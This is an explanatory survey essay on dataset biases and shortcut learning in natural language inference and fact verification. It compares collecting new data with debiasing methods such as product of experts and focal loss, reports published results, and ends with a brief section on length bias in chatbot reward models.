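# Debiasing or new datasets: how to make language models generalise beyond biased training data

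## Biased benchmarks and the argument from cost

Language models learn to sort text into categories by training on large datasets of labelled examples. The habits of the people who write and label these examples create patterns. For example, a certain word may appear mostly under one label, or the sentences under another label may be short. A *dataset bias* is a pattern that predicts the label but is not part of the task. The term does not refer to social prejudice here. A model can learn a *shortcut*, a decision rule based on such a pattern. It will then do well on in-distribution examples, which come from the same source as its training data, because the pattern holds there too. It often fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, which come from a different source or are designed to break the pattern.

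Researchers can respond to a biased dataset by collecting better data or by *debiasing*, which here means keeping the dataset and changing the training procedure so that the model relies less on the bias. In 2019 and 2020, several groups argued that new data was too expensive and that debiasing was therefore the better option. Much of their evidence came from one task, natural language inference.

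### Natural language inference and its training sets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". The label is contradiction, and a person needs both sentences to see why. A model may need only the word "no" in the hypothesis, because that word alone is a strong sign of contradiction in the usual training data.

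The usual training data are two datasets, SNLI and MNLI. For SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each original caption gave one pair for every label, and the full dataset has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each added a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases. The team knew that workers might fall into routines. According to its slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, it revised the workers' FAQ about ten times to discourage overly regular data.

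MNLI followed the same procedure with more varied text. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres, including government documents, fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations, and had 387 annotators write hypotheses for them. The corpus has 433,000 pairs. Only five genres appear in the training set, so the corpus has a "matched" test set from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

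### What the hypothesis gives away

Annotators who must write a false sentence quickly often negate the premise. They can add a purpose or a cause to write a sentence that might be true, or replace a specific word with a general one to write a true sentence. An *annotation artefact* is a dataset bias that annotators introduce through such shortcuts.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such traces by computing, for every word and label, the pointwise mutual information

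PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is high when the word and the label occur together more often than they would if they were independent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" scored high for contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" scored high for entailment in SNLI, and here the researchers could point to a likely cause. The instructions for SNLI illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field, and the model answers were "There are animals outdoors" for a true caption and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for a possible one. Workers seem to have copied the recipe. Length was informative too: half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Yet even the most telling words were not very frequent. The artefacts are many and varied, and a short list of banned words would not remove them.

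How much do they add up to? The standard way to find out is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise nobody can do the task as defined, so the classifier ought to do no better than a rule that always gives the commonest label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural sentence encoder, InferSent. The two groups got nearly the same answer (accuracies in per cent):

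| Dataset | Always the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues allow that some of the excess accuracy could come from legitimate background knowledge, since a few hypotheses are plainly true or false whatever the premise. But background knowledge can hardly explain a doubling of accuracy on SNLI.

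Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on eight further datasets, most of which did not rely on annotators to write the hypotheses. On four of them, the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. Human writing does not explain the whole problem, however, because the model reached 86.6% on a dataset that other researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations, where always guessing the most common label would score 65.4%. The four datasets on which the model showed no gain also had 10,000 pairs or fewer, which may have been too few for it to learn the cues.

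### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test

A hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether ordinary models, which see both sentences, use it. Researchers have built three kinds of test to find out.

The easiest benchmark to build is a *hard subset* of the dataset's own test set. Gururangan and colleagues took the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong and called them hard and the rest easy. ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, scored 85.8% on the whole SNLI test set, 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part. The hard subset comes from the same writers and the same photo captions as the training data, so a gain there is evidence about how a model handles one cue, but little evidence about how it handles unfamiliar text. By construction, the cue also suggests the wrong label on every hard example. A model that learned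 only to distrust the cue could therefore rule out one of the three labels, guess between the other two, and score about 50% without understanding the text.

A *challenge set* consists of new examples on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. The best known for NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected models of three habits. A model might predict entailment whenever

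- all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, as when it infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor";
- the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when it infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced";
- the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as when it infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

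HANS contains examples generated from templates. The habit gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest, so a model that follows it scores 50%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained network, to label MNLI examples. It scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.9% on HANS.

FEVER Symmetric serves the same purpose for fact verification, where a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In the original dataset, FEVER, the label can often be predicted from the wording of the claim alone. Schuster and colleagues took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence about an incompatible state of affairs. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label. A rule based only on the claim can then do no better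 than chance. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, BERT scored 86.0% on the FEVER development set but 56.5% on the symmetric one.

Failure on a challenge set is more informative than success. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues argue that their own test sets, and challenge sets generally, can reveal that a model has the wrong decision rule but cannot confirm that it has the right one. A model that passes HANS no longer relies on the three heuristics HANS tests for, at least on sentences made from templates.

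The remaining option is a *dataset of the same task from another source*. This comes closest to what a user of the model cares about, but it is the hardest to interpret. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MNLI and got 72.3% on the matched test set, 72.1% on the mismatched one and 60.7% on SNLI, where the same model trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. Accuracy was almost unchanged on five unfamiliar genres when the same annotators had written the hypotheses under the same procedure. It was much lower on SNLI, but SNLI differs in genre, workforce and instructions all at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to shortcuts. A good score wouldn't prove that the model avoids shortcuts either. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that MNLI has very similar biases to SNLI, so a shortcut learned from one will often work on the other.

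### The argument

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues start from these failures. They argue that spurious cues are hard to avoid when building a large benchmark, and that collecting new datasets is costly, especially at scale, and so "remains an unsatisfactory solution". They conclude that researchers should find ways to train models on the biased datasets they already have. One method they propose is product of experts, which includes in training a deliberately weak model that is given only the cue. *HypoNLI* (2020) likewise objects that more diverse writing, filtering or repeated rounds of annotation would make dataset construction more time-consuming and expensive.

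Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give another reason to debias, which does not depend on price. Ideas about which biases matter will change. If somebody discovers a new bias after a dataset is finished, a group that debiases can adjust its method and retrain on the same data, while a group that relied on careful collection has to go back to its annotators. This advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because the first group has to model the new bias before it can correct for it, and the second can often patch its dataset without starting afresh.

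Taken as a whole, the case for debiasing needs four premises, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

- *Persistence.* Cues get into any large dataset, however carefully people collect it.
- *Price.* A large replacement dataset costs more than it is worth.
- *Identification.* Somebody can say what the cue is. Both groups assume this: their methods apply to biases that researchers already know.
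- *Transfer.* A model that has learned to resist a known cue does better on data from elsewhere, and not only on a test built against that cue.

Identification and transfer are matters for experiments with debiased models. For persistence and price there is evidence from people who collected new data.

### Do the cues persist?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues support their claim that collection is costly by citing *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018). That paper contains no prices and is about a different task, in which a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending out of two. A classifier given only the endings was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sharma and colleagues gathered 5,000 new stories, asked workers to keep the right and wrong endings close in length and wording, had three people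 check each story, and ended up with 1,571 stories each for validation and testing. The endings-only classifier still scored 64.4% on the new test set.

The citation therefore supports the claim about persistence much better than the claim about cost. Sharma and colleagues also recommend the opposite. They conclude that benchmarks should evolve, and they planned to keep updating theirs.

Three changes to how NLI data is collected also failed to remove bias. For the Chinese dataset *OCNLI* (2020), writers produced three hypotheses per label instead of one, to push them past the easiest idea, but hypothesis-only bias increased. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), Vania, Chen and Bowman paired similar sentences automatically and paid workers only to label them, but word overlap between premise and hypothesis then predicted the label much more strongly than in written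 data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models.

Dataset collectors can weaken particular cues. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had annotators edit a copy of the premise instead of writing in an empty box. The link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no strong new link replaced it. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had linguists inspect the data after each of five weekly rounds, ban the words that most gave away the label and offer small bonuses for harder constructions. Models that saw only the hypothesis were less accurate on this data than on a control group's,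 though still above chance.

The claim that bias persists in new datasets therefore holds with a qualification. None of these studies produced a large dataset free of cues, but several produced data with weaker ones. In their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) point out that refining a dataset deals only with a limited number of recognised biases. Methods that debias against a known cue have the same limit.

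### What annotation costs

Several teams have published what they paid. Vania and colleagues aimed to pay about $15 an hour, which meant 30 cents for each hypothesis about a Wikipedia sentence and 40 cents for each about a news sentence. Their two written datasets of about 3,000 pairs cost $1,445 and $1,791. In the study by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, annotators took three to four minutes per prompt and usually produced three pairs from each.

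At those rates, 433,000 pairs, the size of MNLI, would take 7,200 to 9,600 hours of work, and the writing alone would cost $130,000 to $173,000. This is a rough extrapolation from small projects, but it gives the order of magnitude. Such a sum is serious for a university group and minor for a large company. Du and colleagues describe crowdsourcing as low-cost and scalable, while others call the same kind of dataset costly to replace.

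Involving linguists in data collection costs less than one might expect. Parrish and colleagues put their baseline at 37.8 cents per example. Paying linguists $40 an hour to spend 10 to 12 hours a week on the data raised the cost by 31.2%, to about 50 cents. Adding a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists brought the total increase to 58.5% and had no measurable benefit. Each weekly round yielded only 3,500 examples, so in a larger project the same expert hours would add less to the cost of each example.

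Labelling existing pairs is even cheaper. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 464,000 labels from workers in about a month, at an average of no more than 5 cents each, or about $23,000 in total. Labels cost more when annotators must also explain them. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports a rate of 60 cents per item.

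None of this makes collection prohibitively expensive, but in these comparisons, better procedures did not lead to better generalisation. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tested four new writing procedures against the old one, and the old one gave the best results when they transferred the trained models to other language tasks. Vania and colleagues got twice as many automatically paired examples for the same money, but the models trained on them generalised worse. The linguists' data improved accuracy on some of the HANS examples but not on MNLI's mismatched test set or on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset that people wrote to defeat a model. All these training sets were small, from under 3,000 pairs to about 15,000, and the negative results may not hold at 400,000. Still, the price premise looks incomplete, because a dataset can be affordable without improving generalisation enough to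 be worth buying.

### A test set and a training set are different purchases

In the cost argument, "dataset" can mean a training set or a test set, and their prices differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Replacing MNLI as training data would mean paying for several hundred thousand pairs, while a thousand careful pairs may be enough to test whether a model uses a shortcut. At the rates Vania and colleagues paid, a thousand written pairs, each checked by four further workers, would cost roughly $900 to $1,100. HANS cost even less per example because its sentences were generated from templates.

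When a bias is already known, the alternative to debiasing may be a modest supplement to MNLI rather than a new dataset. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT's failures became less severe when they added HANS-like examples to its training set. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that HANS is easy to solve this way, but they set the option aside because they wanted to show what knowledge of a bias can achieve without examples from the test distribution.

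They still needed some such examples. One of their methods has a setting that controls how strongly the bias-only model, the weak model that sees only the cue, influences training. They had no suitable development data, so they chose its value on the OOD test set itself, which they call an important caveat. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did the same in one comparison on HANS, to keep it fair. When they applied their models to other NLI datasets, they chose the strength of debiasing using labelled development examples from each target dataset. Debiasing saves the cost of a large unbiased training set but still requires a small unbiased test set. A group that also has to tune its method needs a second small set, or its test scores will be too optimistic.

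## Inference and fact checking: training against a known bias

Debiasing can replace new data only if knowing about a bias makes it possible to train a better model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, product of experts and debiased focal loss, and tested them on natural language inference and fact verification. Both methods use a bias-only model's predictions to identify training examples that the bias alone can solve, and the main model learns less from those examples. The researchers discard the bias-only model after training, so the finished classifier needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

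The input to the bias-only model depends on the bias. For FEVER, it is the claim without the evidence, and for SNLI and MNLI, the hypothesis without the premise. For HANS, it is a few computed features: whether the sentence pair fits each of the three habits that HANS tests, how many words overlap, and how similar the words of the two sentences are in BERT's internal representations. The training data contained no HANS examples, but the people who designed the training knew what the test would look like.

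### Product of experts

Write p_M(k) for the probability that the main model gives to label k, and p_B(k) for the probability that the bias-only model gives to it. Product of experts multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_C(k) = p_B(k) · p_M(k) / Σ_j p_B(j) · p_M(j)

For an example with correct label y, the training loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log p_C(y), applied to the combination instead of to the main model alone. The bias-only model trains at the same time on its own cross-entropy loss. If the two models share a sentence encoder, the bias-only loss does not update the encoder, since that would build the cue into the main model.

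The gradient shows how this weakens the shortcut. With respect to the main model's parameters, it is

∇L = − Σ_k [ δ(k, y) − p_C(k) ] · ∇ log p_M(k)

where δ(k, y) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The term in brackets is the strength with which the example pushes the main model's score for label k up or down. Ordinary training has the same form, with p_M(k) in place of p_C(k).

For the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room", an untrained main model might give each of the three labels a probability of one third. A bias-only model that relies on the word "no" might give 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other labels. Because the main model's probabilities are equal, the combined prediction is the same as the bias-only prediction. If contradiction is correct, the upward push on its score is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 in ordinary training.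 If the premise is "The classroom is empty", entailment is correct and the push on its score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The main model therefore learns much less from the example where the cue predicts the correct label than from the one where it predicts the wrong label.

The effect is stronger once the main model has started to use the cue. If the main model also assigns a probability of 0.90 to contradiction, and contradiction is correct, the combined probability is above 0.99 and the training update is almost zero.

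He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same product independently, and their assumptions explain when it should work. They split the input into biased features b and genuine features g, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Then

p(y | b, g) ∝ p(g | y) · p(y | b)

The bias-only model learns the second factor, so the main model has to learn the first for the product to fit the training data. The first factor does not depend on how often the cue occurs with the label, so the second can change on new data without affecting it.

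In real text, biased cues and real evidence are never cleanly separated. The word "no" is a cue, but it also changes what a sentence means. When the bias-only model learns real evidence along with the cue, the main model gets a weaker training signal for using that evidence.

### Debiased focal loss and reweighting

Debiased focal loss keeps the ordinary loss and multiplies it by a weight:

L = − (1 − p_B(y))^γ · log p_M(y)

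The more confidently the bias-only model predicts the correct label, the less the example counts in training. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how steeply the weight falls. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy at γ = 0 and the plain reweighting method that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tested at γ = 1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 unless they were tuning it.

In the example above, the weight at γ = 2 is (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01 when the cue is right and (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 when it is wrong. One example where the cue is wrong therefore counts as much as about 90 where it is right. With plain reweighting, the weights are 0.10 and 0.95, a ratio of 9.5.

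The two losses also differ in where they push. The table gives the push on each label's score in the same example.

| Correct label | Training loss | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (cue right) | Ordinary | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| | Product of experts | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| | Focal, γ = 2 | +0.01 | −0.00 | −0.00 |
| Entailment (cue wrong) | Ordinary | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
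| | Product of experts | −0.90 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| | Focal, γ = 2 | −0.30 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

Focal loss only changes how much weight each example gets. When the cue is misleading, product of experts also changes the direction of the update, so that it most strongly lowers the score of the label the cue suggests.

### Results on tests built against the bias

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each loss. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on in-distribution data, then accuracy on the test built against the bias.

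| In-distribution test / test against the bias | Ordinary | Product of experts | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER / FEVER Symmetric | 86.0 / 56.5 | 86.5 / 66.3 | 83.1 / 64.0 |
| SNLI / SNLI hard | 90.5 / 80.5 | 90.1 / 82.2 | 89.6 / 83.0 |
| MNLI mismatched / its hard subset | 84.5 / 77.6 | 84.9 / 79.2 | 84.9 / 78.9 |
| MNLI matched / HANS | 84.5 / 61.9 | 84.2 / 66.3 | 84.0 / 69.3 |

The best result is on FEVER, where product of experts gained almost ten points on the symmetric set without losing accuracy on the original set. An earlier reweighting method by Schuster and colleagues, which balances the phrases that predict the label, had reached 61.6% on the symmetric set. The debiased model still scored about twenty points lower on the symmetric set than on the original.

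Focal loss raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI hard by 2.5 points but lowered it on the rest of the test set. The hard subset is about a third of the test set, since the hypothesis-only classifier that defines it gets 67% of the examples right. Accuracy on the remaining, easy examples, calculated from the two published scores, fell by 2.7 points, from about 95.5% to 92.8%.

The older and weaker InferSent lost far more accuracy. Focal loss raised its score on SNLI hard from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered its score on the whole test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. By the same calculation, accuracy on the easy examples fell by about 18 points. The model became equally good on easy and hard examples, mostly because it got worse on the easy ones. Product of experts lowered overall accuracy less, to 80.4%, and raised accuracy on the hard subset to 73.7%.

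On HANS, the average also combines a fall and a rise in accuracy. Focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy from 98% to 90% where the shortcut gives the right answer, and raised it from 25% to 49% where the shortcut gives the wrong one. Despite this large improvement, the debiased model still followed the shortcut in about half of the cases where it misleads. It did worst when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, with 24% correct where the shortcut misleads.

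The choice among these methods matters less than having a good bias-only model. Clark and colleagues' plain reweighting reached 69.2% on HANS, the same as focal loss. Their learned-mixin, a product of experts that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, scored 64.0%, or 66.2% with an extra term. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised focal loss to 72.0% by choosing γ on HANS itself, but accuracy on MNLI fell to 82.8%.

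### One bias at a time, or two

MNLI has both kinds of bias: telltale words in the hypothesis and overlap between the sentences. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested whether training against one helps with the other. BERT trained against hypothesis cues improved on the hard subset of MNLI but scored 60.4% to 60.6% on HANS, slightly below the ordinary model's 61.9%. Training against overlap raised the HANS score but improved results on the hard subset by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

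To resist both at once, they trained two separate bias-only models. Joint product of experts multiplies the main model's predictions by those of both bias-only models, and joint focal loss averages the two before computing the weight. They avoided a single bias-only model with all the features because it might learn relations between them. Joint debiasing kept most of both gains:

| Trained against | MNLI hard, product of experts | HANS, product of experts | MNLI hard, focal loss | HANS, focal loss |
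|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BERT) | 77.6 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis cues | 79.2 | 60.4 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Overlap | 77.9 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

One can combine defences if someone has identified each bias and can build a model of it. These results don't suggest that training a model to resist one shortcut makes it more resistant to others.

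He et al. got a different result. They also trained BERT on MNLI against a hypothesis-only model, and BERT's performance on HANS improved sharply. On the word-overlap part, the F1 score for non-entailment, which combines precision and recall, rose from 7.8 to 79.8, higher than the 70.9 they got by training against a bias-only model designed for overlap.

Two differences in the set-up may explain the conflict. Their hypothesis-only model was a fine-tuned BERT, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a shallow classifier. They also trained the debiased model for eight passes over the data and the ordinary one for four, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. HANS scores also vary a good deal between training runs, which is why Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged theirs over four runs.

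### What a bias-only model takes away

He et al. trained the bias-only model first, froze it, and then trained the main model. The mathematics is the same as for product of experts. Their experiments are most useful for showing how much the results depend on the choice of bias-only model, because they tried three. One used only the hypothesis, one used both sentences as unordered bags of words, and one used hand-made features for overlap, negation and length.

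The bag-of-words model was correct on 81.2% of SNLI without using word order. Much of what it had learned was real evidence about meaning, and debiasing against it reduced accuracy. The older ESIM fell from 88.0% to 62.3% when debiased against the bag-of-words model, but only to 86.3% when debiased against the hypothesis-only model. BERT fell less, from 90.8% to 84.7% and 89.8% respectively. He et al. suggest that a weaker model is less able to learn anything beyond the bag of words.

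Deleting every example that the bias-only model gets right was even worse. With the bag-of-words model as the filter, BERT scored 35.8% on SNLI, about what it would score by always giving the same label. On HANS, it did badly on entailment, where it had previously done well. In the remaining examples, the cue always points to a wrong label, so a model can learn the shortcut in reverse.

Overall, debiasing helped most on HANS when the bias-only model used features hand-made for that test. BERT's non-entailment F1 then rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on word overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 on unbroken stretches and from 11.9 to 61.0 on complete grammatical units. Gains were much smaller on a stress test that adds the phrase "false is not true" to provoke the negation shortcut, where BERT's entailment F1 rose from 2.4 with ordinary training to between 4.3 and 17.9 after debiasing. The added phrase makes the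 sentences unlike anything in the training data, and He and colleagues think it may cause errors unrelated to the bias.

They also created an artificial bias of adjustable strength by putting a label word in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The word was the correct label in a chosen share of the training examples and a random label in the rest. In the test set it was always random. When the chosen share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while debiased models lost at most about 5.

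When the cue predicted the label in 100% of training examples, all of the models could only guess. The bias-only model then predicts every training example perfectly, so the main model receives no gradient. He and colleagues conclude that such a case requires more information, for example from "collecting additional data or augmenting examples". Debiasing shifts training towards examples where the cue fails, so the dataset must already contain some.

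They argue against relying on better data collection because training and test data will nearly always differ, however careful the annotators are. Training data comes from chosen texts and hired annotators, while test data comes from the people who eventually use the system. This is a reason to want robust training methods even when new data is affordable.

### Removing the cue from the representation

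An earlier approach tried to remove the cue from the model's internal representations. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis as separate vectors. They added a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. The sign of its gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that make this classifier fail.

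Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. On SNLI hard, where a less biased model should do better, it fell from 68.0% to 66.3%. A variant that replaced some premises with random ones did much worse, with 78.3% on SNLI and 55.6% on SNLI hard.

The cue also remained in the encoder's hypothesis vectors, although the classifier attached during training had failed to predict the label from them. Belinkov and colleagues froze the trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to these vectors, and the new classifier predicted the label nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. A classifier fitted to an encoder with random weights still reached 63.3% accuracy, probably because the pretrained word vectors already carry the cue.

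Karimi Mahabadi et al. object that the hypothesis also contains information the task requires, so removing whatever predicts the label can harm the model. He et al. make the related point that the problem is the relation between a feature and the label, not the feature itself. Product of experts keeps the feature and changes what the model gains by using it. It raised InferSent's score on SNLI hard by 4.8 points, whereas adversarial removal had lowered it. However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined product of experts and debiased focal loss and concluded that debiasing can make the bias easier to recover from the model.

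### The transfer test

All these tests target a bias that the researchers had already identified. The argument from cost needs a model that also does better on ordinary data from elsewhere. The first broad attempt to measure this came from the same group that had tried adversarial removal. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, began with the idea of predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label, a task that no hypothesis-only shortcut can solve. By Bayes' rule,

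log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

where P is the premise and H the hypothesis. They treated the middle term as a constant. What remains rewards a model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalises it for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, which leads back to the adversarial classifier.

When InferSent was trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other test sets, the adversarial version beat the ordinary one on nine of them, mostly by less than two points, and lost about one point on SNLI. The random-premise version beat the ordinary one on only five. Its gains were larger, up to 31 points on the SICK dataset, but it lost 11 points on SNLI on average.

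The largest gain is hard to trust because of its baseline. Ordinary InferSent scored 25.6% on SICK in this experiment, but 54.1% after Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues corrected errors in the code and data preparation and used a smaller encoder.

They then ran their own transfer test, training BERT on SNLI and applying it, without further training, to twelve test sets. Some of these have only two labels, so they merged the model's three predictions into two. The last two columns give the change from ordinary training, in percentage points.

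| Test set | Subject | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | science questions | 67.6 | +3.8 | +1.7 |
| SPR | semantic roles | 59.9 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| QQP | duplicate questions | 67.8 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| JOCI | common-sense inference | 50.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| DPR | what a pronoun refers to | 49.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | mixed, built to avoid hypothesis cues | 54.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
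| MPE | several premises at once | 69.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| ADD1 | adjectives added to nouns | 87.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| FN+ | paraphrases | 53.2 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| SICK | how word meanings combine | 57.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| MNLI, matched | mixed genres | 74.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | mixed genres | 74.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Every change on the first ten test sets is positive, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The average gain is a little over one point with either method, and most of the gap between these scores and the 90.5% that BERT reaches on SNLI remains. If hypothesis cues were the main reason models trained on SNLI fail elsewhere, the gains would probably be larger. Differences in genre, label definitions and the skills the datasets require probably account for more of the loss.

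MNLI is the exception, probably because its biases resemble those of SNLI. Belinkov and colleagues had measured the resemblance by training a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and testing it on the other datasets. On almost all of them it did worse than always giving the most common label, so the SNLI cues were useless or misleading there. On MNLI it beat that baseline by about ten points. Debiasing helps when the new data has different biases or none, but users seldom know in advance what biases it will have.

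Tuning on labelled target examples is a bigger problem for the argument from cost. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that the amount of debiasing has to suit each target dataset, because the datasets share the training data's bias to different degrees. For focal loss they varied γ, and for product of experts they varied a similar setting that controls the influence of the bias-only model. They tried values from 0.4 to 5 and kept the best one for each target. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* uses the same procedure.

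This is a legitimate way to choose a setting, but it gives the debiased models an advantage, because each could be tuned to the target while ordinary BERT had no corresponding setting to adjust. The gains are around one point, so the selection could explain a noticeable part of them. A comparison at one fixed strength for all targets would show how much, as would an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same development examples, but the published results include neither.

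The GLUE diagnostic set comes closest to a test without labelled target data, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings for it using MNLI development examples. On the diagnostic set, BERT gained 0.6 points with product of experts and 0.7 with focal loss. InferSent gained 0.4 points with product of experts but lost 1.9 with focal loss.

The InferSent results are less consistent overall, although the researchers tuned a second setting as well. Product of experts beat the ordinary model on nine of the twelve test sets, and focal loss beat it on ten. With product of experts, the score fell by 1.1 points on SciTail, which had the largest gain with BERT, and rose by 9.2 on SPR. The same experiment included new versions of the two earlier methods from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, and both did worse on average than ordinary training. However, that comparison deserves little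 weight, because the published scores of the two methods are identical on all twelve test sets, which is very unlikely for two different procedures.

The claim that debiasing makes new data unnecessary is therefore too broad. A group that has SNLI can gain about a point without buying a new training set if it uses a small labelled sample from its own domain to choose the debiasing strength. The sample may be cheap, but it is still new data, and each further domain needs its own. Without such a sample, a group cannot choose the strength this way or find out whether debiasing has made its model worse, as it did on MNLI.

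A group that has labelled target examples can also train on them. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI, with and without debiasing, and then fine-tuned it on growing amounts of target data. For SICK, whose biases differ from those of SNLI, the debiased models were usually better starting points, especially with very little target data. For MNLI they had almost no advantage. In this experiment, debiasing made a small amount of new data more useful but did not replace it.

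### Length bias in reward models

Researchers later used product of experts to train chatbots. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, giving longer answers higher scores whatever their content. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paired a large main model with a small bias-only model. They added noise to the small model's input to blur the meaning, so that the small model would learn mainly from length. In one comparison, the chatbot's answers became about 15% shorter, and human judges preferred them 57% of the time, counting ties as half, over those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model.

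*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also fits a separate model to the effect of length, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias in all five reward models they tested, and several of the newer ones had overcorrected and penalised long correct answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reviewed 30 studies of such corrections, including the one by Shen and colleagues, and found that none had enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. In their own experiment, a simple penalty on length shortened a chatbot's answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

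## Question answering: debiasing, and what the test sets measure

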